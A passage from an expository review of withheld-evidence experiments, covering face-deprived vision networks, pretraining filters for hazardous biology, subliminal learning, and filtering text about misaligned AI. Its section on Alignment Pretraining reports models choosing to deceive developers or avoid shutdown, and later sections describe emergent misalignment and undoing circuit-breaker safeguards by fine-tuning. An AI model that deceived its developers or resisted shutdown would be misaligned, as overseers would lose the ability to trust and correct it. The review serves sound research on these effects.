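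This removed 48 percent of the pictures, including many without faces, and left 662,619 in 736 categories. For comparison, Xu and colleagues used an AlexNet that other researchers had trained on all of ImageNet. They made the same comparison with ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network.

| | AlexNet, all pictures | AlexNet, no faces | ResNet-18, all pictures | ResNet-18, no faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
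| Faces recognized as faces (%) | 93.9 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Photographs matched to the right person (%) | 65.9 | 69.3 | 59.8 | 65.3 |

Xu and colleagues describe the deprived AlexNet as having no significant deficit in either ability. For detection, the significance test they report compared average accuracy over all 205 categories, only one of which was faces. That average hardly changed (68.6 against 67.4 percent), but the share of faces the network missed more than doubled, from 6.1 to 13.5 percent.

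Both tests used the network's existing convolutional layers, with a new classifier trained on top of them. The detection classifier learned from 70 photographs of faces and 70 pictures from each of 204 other categories. The identification classifier learned from 250 photographs of each of 133 people, 33,250 in total. Each classifier had about 177 million weights in its first layer alone.

The complete system in each test had therefore learned from direct evidence. As with the classifiers for number, the scores show only that the network's activity contained usable information. Xu and colleagues don't report training the same classifiers on an untrained AlexNet, so we can't tell how much of that information came from learning about other objects.

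The selectivity results don't have this problem, because they came from the network's own units. Xu and colleagues examined the 256 channels (filters) in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They counted a channel as face-selective if its average response to faces was higher than to any of the other 204 categories, and significantly higher than to the second-highest. They found four such channels in the normal network and two in the deprived one.

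The deprived channels were much less selective than the normal ones. On average, they responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times for the normal channels. The most selective deprived channel had a ratio of 1.36, which was below the 1.43 of the least selective normal channel.

Xu and colleagues trained five more deprived networks, and each had one or two face-selective channels. Chance would produce about as many channels that respond most to faces, since if each of 256 channels had a top category picked at random from 205, faces would be the top category for 1.25 of them on average. But chance alone wouldn't make the response to faces significantly stronger than the response to the second-highest category, and the channels also responded more to faces than to tools in a separate set of pictures.

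Channels in the normal network responded more strongly to upright faces than to inverted faces, but in the deprived network the difference was small and not significant. The deprived network also represented faces more like other objects, which Xu and colleagues think explains why it did better at identification. If faces aren't grouped tightly, it may be easier to tell one person from another. But they measured accuracy in only one deprived network of each design, so the improvement could be due to random variation or some other difference in training.

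A reviewer of the preprint of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived* objected that, because the comparison network was ready-made, any difference between the two networks might have nothing to do with the content of the pictures. A control test partly addresses this objection. Xu and colleagues measured how similarly each network represented different faces and different bowling pins, a category that neither network had learned. This similarity differed between the networks by 0.16 for faces but only 0.005 for bowling pins, so deprivation seems to have had an effect specific to faces.

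Xu and colleagues attribute the surviving channels to experience with other objects, from which a network can assemble face-like features. Some of those objects were animals. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories of dog, and a dog's face also has two eyes above a nose and a mouth. The filter targeted only primate faces and human-like ones, so any dogs that remained were good indirect evidence about faces. Xu and colleagues also assume that networks have no built-in tendency to develop face units, but results from untrained networks call that assumption into question.

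### Face units before training

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, by Seungdae Baek and colleagues, reports face-selective units in AlexNets with random weights. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (standard deviation 63 across networks) responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces. Baek and colleagues also tested the units on new faces, which makes chance selection among thousands of units an unlikely explanation.

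These units responded less to faces whose parts had been rearranged, so they were not just detecting eyes or skin texture. They also responded less to inverted faces. This inversion effect may be weaker evidence of specialized face processing than researchers often assume, because a unit chosen for its strong response to upright faces might well respond less to inverted ones even with random weights.

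To test face detection, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the units' responses to 40 pictures of faces and 40 pictures of other things. In one network, a classifier that used only the 465 face-selective units did about as well as one that used all 43,264. But a classifier could also detect faces from units selective for other categories, so detection did not depend on the face-selective units.

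The untrained networks had units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including a flower called the gazania. An architectural prior specific to faces wouldn't explain this. Categories whose pictures formed a tighter cluster in the networks' responses tended to have more selective units, and the researchers suggest that faces produce selective units because their layout is simple. If so, the networks have a general bias towards simple, distinctive arrangements.

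They then trained networks on three sets of pictures: 500 ImageNet categories without recognizable faces, all of ImageNet, and all of ImageNet plus a category of faces. Training without faces reduced the number of face-selective units from 4,267 to 2,452. It also made the units less selective and face detection less accurate. Adding the face category improved selectivity and detection, although the networks still had fewer face-selective units than before training.

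Baek and colleagues compare the first result with the loss of face patches in deprived monkeys. But training on all of ImageNet, which has many pictures containing faces but no face category, also made the units less selective. The reported effect was larger, at 0.82 against 0.68, where 1 would mean no overlap in selectivity between trained and untrained units. The loss therefore can't be due only to missing faces. Training a network to sort objects may weaken face units whenever the task doesn't reward recognizing faces.

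These results make the origin of Xu and colleagues' channels less clear. Some of the channels' selectivity could be left over from the initial weights rather than created by experience with objects. But Baek and colleagues counted units at individual positions in the picture, and no particular filter produced most of them. Xu and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions, so random units of this kind might not have passed their test. Running that test on the same networks before training would settle the question.

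### Learning faces from object features

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, criticize studies that only measure how units respond. A unit may be active when a network is shown a face even if the network can't perform any task involving faces. They compare inferring face processing from this activity to recording from a visual neuron while playing sounds and concluding that the neuron processes sound. They therefore trained networks on objects, then retrained only the last layer on faces.

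In Zhao and colleagues' first experiment, five networks learned to distinguish faces from objects with over 97 percent accuracy. The networks started with weights trained on ImageNet, which Zhao and colleagues regarded as free of human faces because its maintainers had blurred them. But the blurring dates from 2021, and Xu and colleagues had used ImageNet weights from the same software library as their example of a network trained on faces. If the weights came from the original pictures, the networks had already been trained on many faces before the experiment.

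The second experiment is better evidence because the team trained its own networks on Caltech-256, a smaller image collection, after removing the people from it. The team also trained versions without the collection's animals. The test used pareidolia, the illusion of a face in an object such as a pile of food. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified as faces.

| Network | Pareidolia pictures, animals in training | Ordinary pictures, animals in training | Pareidolia pictures, no animals in training | Ordinary pictures, no animals in training |
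|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet169 | 47 | 38 | 52 | 41 |
| ResNet101 | 24 | 11 | 29 | 24 |
| VGG16 | 37 | 31 | 38 | 35 |
| VGG13 | 37 | 31 | 37 | 31 |
| VGG11 | 38 | 32 | 37 | 35 |

When trained without animals, three of the five networks still classified pareidolia pictures as faces significantly more often than ordinary ones. In VGG16 and VGG11, the difference shrank to 3 and 2 points and was no longer significant. But neither drop was statistically significant, so the results don't show whether these two networks kept or lost the effect.

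The networks also classified between 24 and 41 percent of ordinary pictures as faces, which suggests that they were poor face detectors outside their training data. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because the ordinary pictures came from STL-10, where six of the ten categories are animals, including cats, dogs and monkeys. Correctly detecting a monkey's face in one of these pictures would have lowered a network's pareidolia score.

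Most of the networks were also less likely to recognize inverted faces than upright ones, whether or not they had been trained on animals. Xu and colleagues had found no such effect in their deprived AlexNet, but they tested channels that had never learned from faces. Zhao and colleagues tested their networks after retraining the last layer on more than 12,000 pictures of faces, most of them presumably upright, so this direct exposure to faces could have produced the effect.

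For identification, they retrained the last layer to recognize 1,000 people. Networks first trained on ImageNet averaged 34 percent accuracy, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Those first trained on Caltech-256 averaged 20 percent, whether or not the training images included animals. Object features therefore contain a good deal of information about a person's identity. The similar result without animals counts against the idea that such features depend on animal faces, though the last layer still had to learn from human faces.

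### Face patches and natural images

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues could have found a face patch like the ones missing from the deprived monkeys, because a patch is a cluster of face-selective neurons close together in the brain, and the order of the channels in an AlexNet is arbitrary. Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks of the primate inferior*, addressed this by arranging units in space and training networks both to recognize objects and to keep the connections between units short.

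These networks developed clusters of face units much like those in monkeys, and connections between the clusters. They did so when trained on a range of naturalistic pictures, but not on highly unnatural ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that face patches could result from a general anatomy, a need to recognize objects, and pressure to save wiring. This is again a general prior that needs suitable data. But natural photographs often include people, so the result does not by itself show that patches can develop without faces.

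The conference abstract *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain with DNN* reports that a network trained on natural photographs developed selectivity for faces, places and food. Another network, trained on objects cut out from their backgrounds, did not develop robust selectivity for any of these. Face selectivity can therefore depend on properties of the training pictures that an experimenter might not think of as evidence about faces.

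### The details that identify a person

The studies of object-trained networks suggest that features learned from objects are useful for telling people apart. In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel asked whether a network relies on the same details of a face as people do. They used earlier experiments to divide facial features into critical and non-critical ones. The critical features are hair, lip thickness, eyebrow thickness, and the colour and shape of the eyes. When they changed five critical features in a photograph of George Clooney, people no longer recognized him, but he remained recognizable when they changed five others, such as mouth size or the distance between the eyes.

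The study compared a network trained on photographs of 1,000 people with a network of the same design trained on ImageNet objects. In the face-trained network, changing critical features altered the representation of a face much more than changing other features did. This difference was much smaller in the object-trained network. It was also smaller in the early layers of both networks.

The group also tested whether the networks could tell if two photographs showed the same person. They measured the distance between a network's representations of the two photographs and counted the pair as the same person if the distance was below a cutoff. The face-trained network was right 96.5 percent of the time and the object-trained network 69.8 percent. Chance is 50 percent, so the object-trained network's margin above chance was about 43 percent of the face-trained network's.

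This test is harder than the one Xu and colleagues used. Their classifier learned from hundreds of photographs of the people it later had to identify. Here, the object-trained network had no training in identification, and the researchers chose only the cutoff. The lower score is probably a better guide to what a network can do with faces before anyone trains it to tell people apart.

However, Abudarham and colleagues did not withhold faces from the object-trained network. It learned from standard ImageNet pictures, many of which include people, but its task never required it to tell people apart. Its poor performance therefore shows that seeing faces in the background isn't enough when the objective doesn't reward identifying them.

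Retraining the last layers on faces removed much of the difference. Accuracy rose to 83.3 percent when the group retrained only the final block of layers and the output, and retraining from one block earlier made the network's representation similar to that of the fully face-trained one. This helps reconcile the results with those of Zhao and colleagues, because most of an object-trained network can apparently be used for faces too, but its last few layers have to learn from faces which details matter.

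In *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features, and identity face*, Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2024) then studied how much direct evidence networks need to match photographs of faces. They trained networks on 64 combinations of the number of people, from 2 to 1,000, and the number of photographs of each, from 1 to 300. Matching accuracy never exceeded 75 percent with fewer than 10 people, however many photographs there were of each. It also stayed below 75 percent with only one photograph per person, even with 1,000 people.

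A network trained on only one photograph of each person can't learn which differences between photographs to ignore. With 500 or more people, 10 photographs of each were enough for a network to represent two views of the same person as more alike than the same view of two different people. Across all 64 combinations, accuracy correlated much more strongly with sensitivity to critical features (0.95) than with sensitivity to the other features (0.56).

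Direct evidence for identifying people therefore consists of several different photographs of the same person. A collection of a million faces, each of a different person, would contain plenty of direct evidence for detecting faces but almost none for identifying people. Filtering out every face removes both kinds of evidence.

### Which features survived

Face selectivity still appeared in the deprived networks, but it was much weaker. The deprived monkeys had no face patches but did respond weakly to faces, so the two results are more alike than the papers' titles suggest. Neither result supports a strong target-specific prior. The networks' remaining selectivity could come from the initial weights, from training on objects and animals, or from both.

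The networks kept information that a classifier could use to detect faces, but researchers had to train the classifier on faces. Untrained networks also contain such information, so finding it after deprivation is weak evidence of indirect generalization. Sugita's monkeys preferred faces without any such training, which is stronger evidence that detection can survive deprivation, but Arcaro and colleagues' monkeys did not show this preference.

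In networks, the evidence for face abilities without face training is weakest for identification. Networks trained on objects develop features that help them learn to identify people, but without that further training they identify people poorly and rely much less on the details that matter to humans. Sugita's monkeys could tell individual faces apart, but nobody has shown whether they used those details.

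A better experiment would use the controls used for filtered text: shared initial weights and a comparison network trained with an equal number of unrelated pictures removed. The experimenter could then test whether each network can tell if two photographs show the same unfamiliar person, without first training a classifier on faces. Repeating the test before training, and on networks that had never seen animals, would help separate the effects of the initial weights, animal faces and other objects.

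## Knowledge and behaviour filtered out of language models

Developers of language models sometimes withhold data because they want the model to lack something, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Like experimenters, they have to ask whether a low test score means the knowledge is absent, and whether the model could still learn it from the remaining text.

### Hazardous biology

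O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text about hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as the networks of Patil and colleagues. The stronger of two filters deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage.

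The test was a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. With four options, guessing gives 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent, which alone would be weak evidence of biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. On this version, the filtered models scored at about chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though some other safeguards lowered that score further.

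The filtered models showed no apparent decline in reading comprehension, everyday reasoning or general knowledge outside biology, so they weren't just worse models overall. They also did well when the question came with a passage that contained the answer, so they could evidently handle the vocabulary and format but lacked the information.

A model can also have knowledge that it does not show. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which leaves the training data unchanged and later scrambles the model's activations on hazardous topics. A little further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking. That text taught no hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same training did not give the filtered models this knowledge. They also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter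 had removed, far more than it took to defeat the other safeguards.

This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent, but not that it had come only from the hazardous passages. In the final stage of training, a weaker filter ran the flagged documents through a classifier and deleted only 5.0 percent of all documents, so almost half of what the stronger filter deleted at that stage was text classified as acceptable. Much of it was presumably ordinary technical biology, from which a model might have inferred some of the answers.

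A model's test score can rise without the model learning more facts. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the last stage of training, hoping to make the models even more ignorant, but the models' test scores often rose. Since false documents should not teach true answers, the team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

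Later work suggests that a model trained on filtered data still has a head start in learning what was removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also interleaved training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as it did after filtering alone. The extra steps may have erased something useful about medicine that the model had learned from the remaining text, or they may have damaged its ability to learn medicine, and the comparison doesn't show which.

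### Recovering a fact from scattered hints

A developer who deletes every statement of a fact from the training text may still leave text that implies it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact from such text. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres, but the researchers never told the model that City 50337 was Paris.

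A single distance places the city on a circle around Santiago. A second distance leaves at most two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. The researchers made this harder by adding errors of up to 200 kilometres and using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They supplied about 5,000 examples each for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. A model that had learned the five cities, but not which code name stood for which city, would have averaged 20 percent. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked to pick a common food of City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent.

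GPT-3.5 was no better than the baseline at identifying the cities when given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them. The trained models therefore probably inferred the answers during training rather than while answering.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were given, but the ability was unreliable. In one task, the models saw the outputs of two unnamed arithmetic functions. They predicted new outputs almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying the functions, though still better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models from 2023 and 2024 were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous in this way, but their comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that the ability may grow with scale.

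The choice of cities also made the result look stronger than it was. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 chose Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The distances narrowed the answer to a region, and a prior in favour of famous cities led the model to pick a famous one there. That prior came from earlier training, not the architecture.

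GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Paris, and the researchers withheld only the link between a city and its code name, so this was not strictly a withheld-evidence experiment. That prior training helps explain why their models recovered the missing fact while those of O'Brien and colleagues did not. Thousands of examples pointed to one city that the training data already covered. A specialised fact in biology may have no such indirect evidence, and if it does, a broad filter removes much of it. "A beautiful five days" and the invented wugs also differed in how much indirect evidence the models had.

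### Text about misaligned AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. The facts that disappeared when Sindlinger and colleagues filtered them out fit the first part. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) test the second part by asking whether language models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems that behave badly.

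Each of 4,174 questions described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding being shut down. The filtered model, again with 6.9 billion weights, had learned from text that excluded documents that used common AI terms or described robots and other intelligent machines negatively. Other models learned from unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, which was the measure of a model's misalignment. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first column but not those in the second. For the last column, the models had also been through post-training, a later stage that teaches a model to behave as an assistant, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

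| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations | Covered situations, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 |
| Bad AI added only at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |

The filtered model's 31 percent misalignment score can be explained without any misaligned tendency, whether built in or learned. The questions have two options, so a model with no preference would score 50 percent. A model that reliably chose the aligned action on 38 percent of the questions and chose at random on the rest would score 31 percent.

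The filtered model's preference for the aligned action does need explaining. Nothing obvious in an architecture would make a model favour honesty, but human writing mostly presents lying and grabbing power as wrong. The same writing could also explain some of the misaligned choices, since the filter left in centuries of text about people who lie, cling to office and fear death. An experimenter could test this by removing or rewriting some of the text about people while leaving the text about AI unchanged.

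Some misalignment text may also have leaked through the filter. Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to catch all 230 examples of misalignment text in a set they had labelled by hand, so its perfect recall on those examples does not show how much it missed in 550 billion tokens.

The 14-point difference between the unfiltered and filtered models is less certain than it looks. The team trained one model per corpus, and the published error bars cover only changes in the wording and order of the options. The filter also removed over 9 percent of the documents, including technical ones about machine learning, and the team did not train a comparison model with the same amount of unrelated text removed. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score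 exactly 50 percent. This tendency may account for some of the unfiltered model's apparent misalignment.

The added documents are stronger evidence that text can create the tendency. Documents about badly behaved AI, added in the last 1 percent of training, raised the rate of misaligned choices to 73.5 percent, well above chance. Examples of good behaviour lowered the rate to 9 percent, and lowered it almost as much in situations that none of the documents described. A strong built-in tendency towards misalignment should have been harder to change.

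Personality tests make the filtered model harder to interpret. Its answers about traits such as agreeableness were close to chance, and it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about how an "AI system" ought to behave. That would explain scores near 50 percent, but filtering moved the score on the misalignment questions away from 50. On those questions, the model may have relied on what it had learned about people, but nobody has tested this.

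Filtering also failed to prevent later misalignment. When the team trained the models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, regardless of what their earlier training data contained about AI. This kind of spread therefore doesn't require descriptions of misaligned AI. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in an artificial world small enough to allow repeated training from scratch. For easy tasks, the share made little difference to how widely misalignment spread. For harder tasks, the model seemed to need earlier exposure to build the representations involved, which makes that exposure a building stone in Lorenz's sense.

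### A trait passed on through numbers

In all of these experiments, one can see how the remaining text might bear on the target, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case with no such visible connection. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, they told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

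A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose the same weight, w, sets both the strength of its preference for cats, which is w, and the number it writes, which is 3w. Teacher and student both start with w = 1. Strengthening the teacher's preference for cats raises its w to 1.1, so it writes 3.3 instead of 3. A student that learns to write 3.3 must raise its own w to 1.1, which strengthens its preference for cats too. If the student had separate weights for cats and numbers, learning to write 3.3 would leave its preference for cats unchanged.

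Real networks have billions of weights, but similar reasoning applies if teacher and student start from the same ones. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the numerical outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size α to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

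δ = α J<sup>T</sup>JΔ, so that δ · Δ = α‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about, and it points partly towards that change if the change affected the outputs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) attributes an argument of this kind to Cloud and colleagues. The argument does not guarantee that the student will acquire the trait, because the teacher's change may include more than the trait. It also fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, since the student's outputs then depend on its weights in a different way.

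*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the activations. Numbers from a teacher with the usual instructions passed on almost none of the trait once that direction was removed, while adding the direction to a model without any instructions made its numbers pass on the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, so the trait is not carried by particular numbers that stand for cats.

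Researchers disagree about which conditions subliminal learning requires. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that transfer can occur without shared initial weights, training text or even architecture. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it as most consistent when both models derive from the same model, but possible between different models if the teacher's outputs cover a broad range of subjects. Shared starting weights therefore make subliminal learning easier but are apparently not essential. Different networks may develop internal structures similar enough for transfer on their own.

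Some also suspected that the effect depended on the training method, either on low-rank adapters (LoRA), which adjust a small set of added weights, or on a particular kind of optimizer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with other optimizers and cites work that found transfer with adapters of every size once the training settings suited them. It is less clear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment whose teacher always loves owls can't distinguish a student that has learned to like owls from one that is merely more likely to mention them.

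For withheld-evidence experiments, the important consequence is that topic is a poor guide to what counts as related data. A better definition uses the effect on the weights. In the notation used for influence functions, with q now the gradient of the feature's strength, one small training step on an example with gradient g changes that strength by about

−α q · g.

The example is evidence for the feature if this is positive. The gradients depend on the network's current weights, so the same list of numbers can be evidence about cats for one network and irrelevant to another, and no one could tell which by reading the list.

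Almost every example will have some tiny effect by accident, so the definition should count only an effect that adds up over many examples and exceeds that of random data. The definition could also make indirect generalization true automatically, because whatever helped the network would count as evidence. Naming the data in advance and retraining without them, as Misra and Mahowald did, avoids this circularity.

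Developers already run into the difference between what training data is about and how it affects a model. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a model instructed to act harmfully produced records of an AI using software tools. Models trained on these records became misaligned even when the harmful actions had been deleted. The researchers suspect that the harmful tendency was spread thinly through the rest of the records. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that its filter removes words related to a dangerous subject, while an ideal filter would remove words that improve a dangerous ability. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tried to filter by effect, using a program that predicts what misbehaviour a data set will cause. On a multiple-choice test, this method led to less misalignment than an ordinary content classifier in three of four models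 and tied with it in the fourth.

### Withholding all talk of consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner developed the AI Consciousness Test, a withheld-evidence experiment to find out whether an AI has conscious experience. Nobody has carried it out in full. Asking an AI about its experience is useless if it has read what people say about theirs, because it could repeat them. *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2019), published in the magazine Nautilus, describes the test's two steps. Developers first keep the AI from learning about consciousness and any idea derived from it. They then see whether it can arrive at ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies and discuss them fluently.

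The reasoning resembles Lorenz's about the stickleback. The AI has a grasp of experience, which it could have got only from other people's words or from its own experiences. The developers removed the words, so by this reasoning the AI must have experiences.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call the test promising but object that it has an "audience problem", because few people hold views that would make it both necessary and convincing. People who would credit any sufficiently sophisticated machine with consciousness don't need the test. Others want one because they suspect that a machine built very differently from a brain could talk like us and feel nothing, but that suspicion applies just as much to a machine that talks fluently about reincarnation.

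Someone who accepts that talk can be evidence of experience would still have to consider the other explanations for why such talk survives filtering. Leakage is almost certain, since a single ghost story or a remark about a dream would break the rule. Even if the developers caught all of those, the remaining text would still have been written by conscious people, who write "I see what you mean" and "if I were you" and describe one character knowing something another doesn't. A model that has learned from this text how to take someone's point of view, and that objects can change owners, has most of what it needs to write a story about two people changing bodies. That would be indirect generalization, and the results with Paris and "a beautiful five days" suggest that models can readily make such combinations.

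The conversation could also supply information that the training data lacked. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology when given a passage containing the information. An examiner who explains the idea of leaving one's body before asking a model about it gives the model a similar passage.

A stricter filter would not fix the test. Words for seeing, wanting and hurting occur throughout human writing, and a model trained without them might be unable to discuss much at all, in which case its failure would not be evidence about whether it had experiences. Grammar experiments can avoid a similar problem by comparing networks known to differ in what they have learned. Researchers can't make such a comparison for consciousness, because nobody knows of one language model that certainly has experiences and another that certainly doesn't.

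Developers could still train a series of models on corpora with less and less text about inner life. If the models talked less about swapping bodies as that text was removed, the text would be the likely source. If even the last model still talked about it, developers would have to consider a prior that favours such ideas, which a network could have without feeling anything.

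## Where the comparison with animal experiments holds and fails

Lorenz used deprivation experiments to find out what is innate in animals. It is unclear what "innate" could mean for something a network keeps after filtering, because a network has no parents and usually starts from random weights. The meaning is unclear even for animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson listed 26 proposed definitions in 2006 and found only eight without an obvious fault.

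### What "innate" has meant

On one account, a trait is innate if every normal member of the species develops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples. Nearly everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst and acquires the typical human gut bacteria, but neither trait seems innate. The closest equivalent of a species among networks is a group with the same architecture and different initial weights. If all the networks in such a group learn English well, they will all assign a higher probability to "the cat slept" than to "cat the slept". The account would classify this trait as innate, although networks trained on text with the article after the noun would presumably do the opposite.

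Another account is based on how much a trait depends on the environment. Biologists draw a graph called a norm of reaction, which shows how a trait varies with the environment for a given set of genes. If the line is flat, the trait develops the same way across the range of environments. The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested that this may be all we can save of the old idea of innateness.

This account is easy to apply to networks. The architecture and training procedure take the place of the genes, the training data take the place of the environment, and the graph shows the strength of the feature. An experimenter can train one architecture on a hundred corpora and plot the result, which is impossible with a monkey. But no grammatical feature would survive training on pure noise, so whether the line is flat depends on which corpora the experimenter includes. For example, Yao and colleagues'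 networks kept some preference for putting short phrases first when the corpus had no datives, but lost or reversed it when the word order of the other sentences changed too.

The philosopher André Ariew distinguishes traits that are universal because their development doesn't depend on a certain condition from traits that are universal because the condition they depend on is always present. He counts only the first kind as innate. Male rats, for example, can copulate only if certain spinal nerve cells develop properly, which depends on how much their mothers lick them as pups. Nearly all male pups get enough licking, so the ability is universal but not innate in Ariew's sense. His critics find this conclusion hard to accept, but the distinction is the right one for networks. A feature may appear in every network trained on English because the architecture favours it, or because English text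 always contains the related constructions from which networks learn it.

Fiona Cowie and Richard Samuels define a trait as innate if psychology has to take it as given because no psychological process explains how it was acquired. This definition would wrongly count some effects of brain injury as innate. The railway worker Phineas Gage reportedly acquired new personality traits when an iron rod went through his brain, and no psychological process explains how he acquired them. Samuels therefore adds that an innate trait must develop under normal conditions.

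If we treat training as the counterpart of an animal's psychological processes, only what is present before training counts as innate, including units in an untrained AlexNet that respond to four dots by chance. The Deep Image Prior's bias toward natural-looking pictures would not count, because it appears only as the optimizer adjusts the weights, even though it is a much better example of something the architecture contributes.

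*Conceived This Way* (2018) makes innateness a matter of degree, based on how much different factors contribute to a trait's development. This is difficult to apply to networks when the effects of architecture and data depend on each other, because their contributions are then hard to separate.

People also assume too much when they hear the word "innate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people read about birdsong that was or wasn't fixed, typical of the species, or useful to the bird. Each property on its own made them more willing to call the song innate, and scientists answered much like everyone else. Someone who hears that a grammatical rule is innate in transformers may likewise assume that training can't change it. But McCoy and colleagues' tree-based networks, which had a strong prior for moving the main auxiliary, learned to move the first one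 when the data clearly supported that rule.

### Calluses and convolution

In 1965 Lorenz adopted the remaining account, which ties innateness to natural selection. Browne explains in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* that Lorenz accepted Lehrman's point that no behaviour develops independently of the environment. He now applied the word "innate" only to the inherited information that makes an animal fit its surroundings.

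The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses calluses to illustrate the difference between acquired and inherited information. The calluses on a woman's palms carry information about where her skin gets rubbed, which she acquired by using her hands. Ostriches are born with calluses at the pressure points on their legs, before anything has rubbed them there, so the information must have come from their ancestors through natural selection. Lorenz endorsed a comparison between this process and pure induction. On this view, a species accumulates information about its environment without any reasoning and stores it in its genes.

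Such information can go out of date. Browne retells a report by the biologist Ernst Mayr about sticklebacks on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula, whose males turned from red to black some 8,000 years ago. Given a choice between a black male and a red one, females still chose the red one five times out of six.

Networks seem to have nothing like this, because experimenters usually draw the initial weights at random. The same draw is equally likely whether the network is about to learn English or Japanese, so it can't carry information about either. If a network has an equivalent of the ostrich's calluses, it must be somewhere other than the initial weights.

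The architecture is the obvious place to look for inherited information in a neural network. Engineers try out designs, keep the ones that score well, and copy them with variations, which is a form of selection. Bencomo and colleagues note that convolutional networks were designed with an explicit bias towards data arranged in a grid, such as images. Weight sharing suits images because a cat can appear anywhere in a picture, and no network had to learn this from its own training data. By Lorenz's standard, this is inherited information. Like the sticklebacks' taste in males, it persists where it no longer fits. A convolutional network still shares weights between positions even if someone scrambles the pixels of every picture in the same way.

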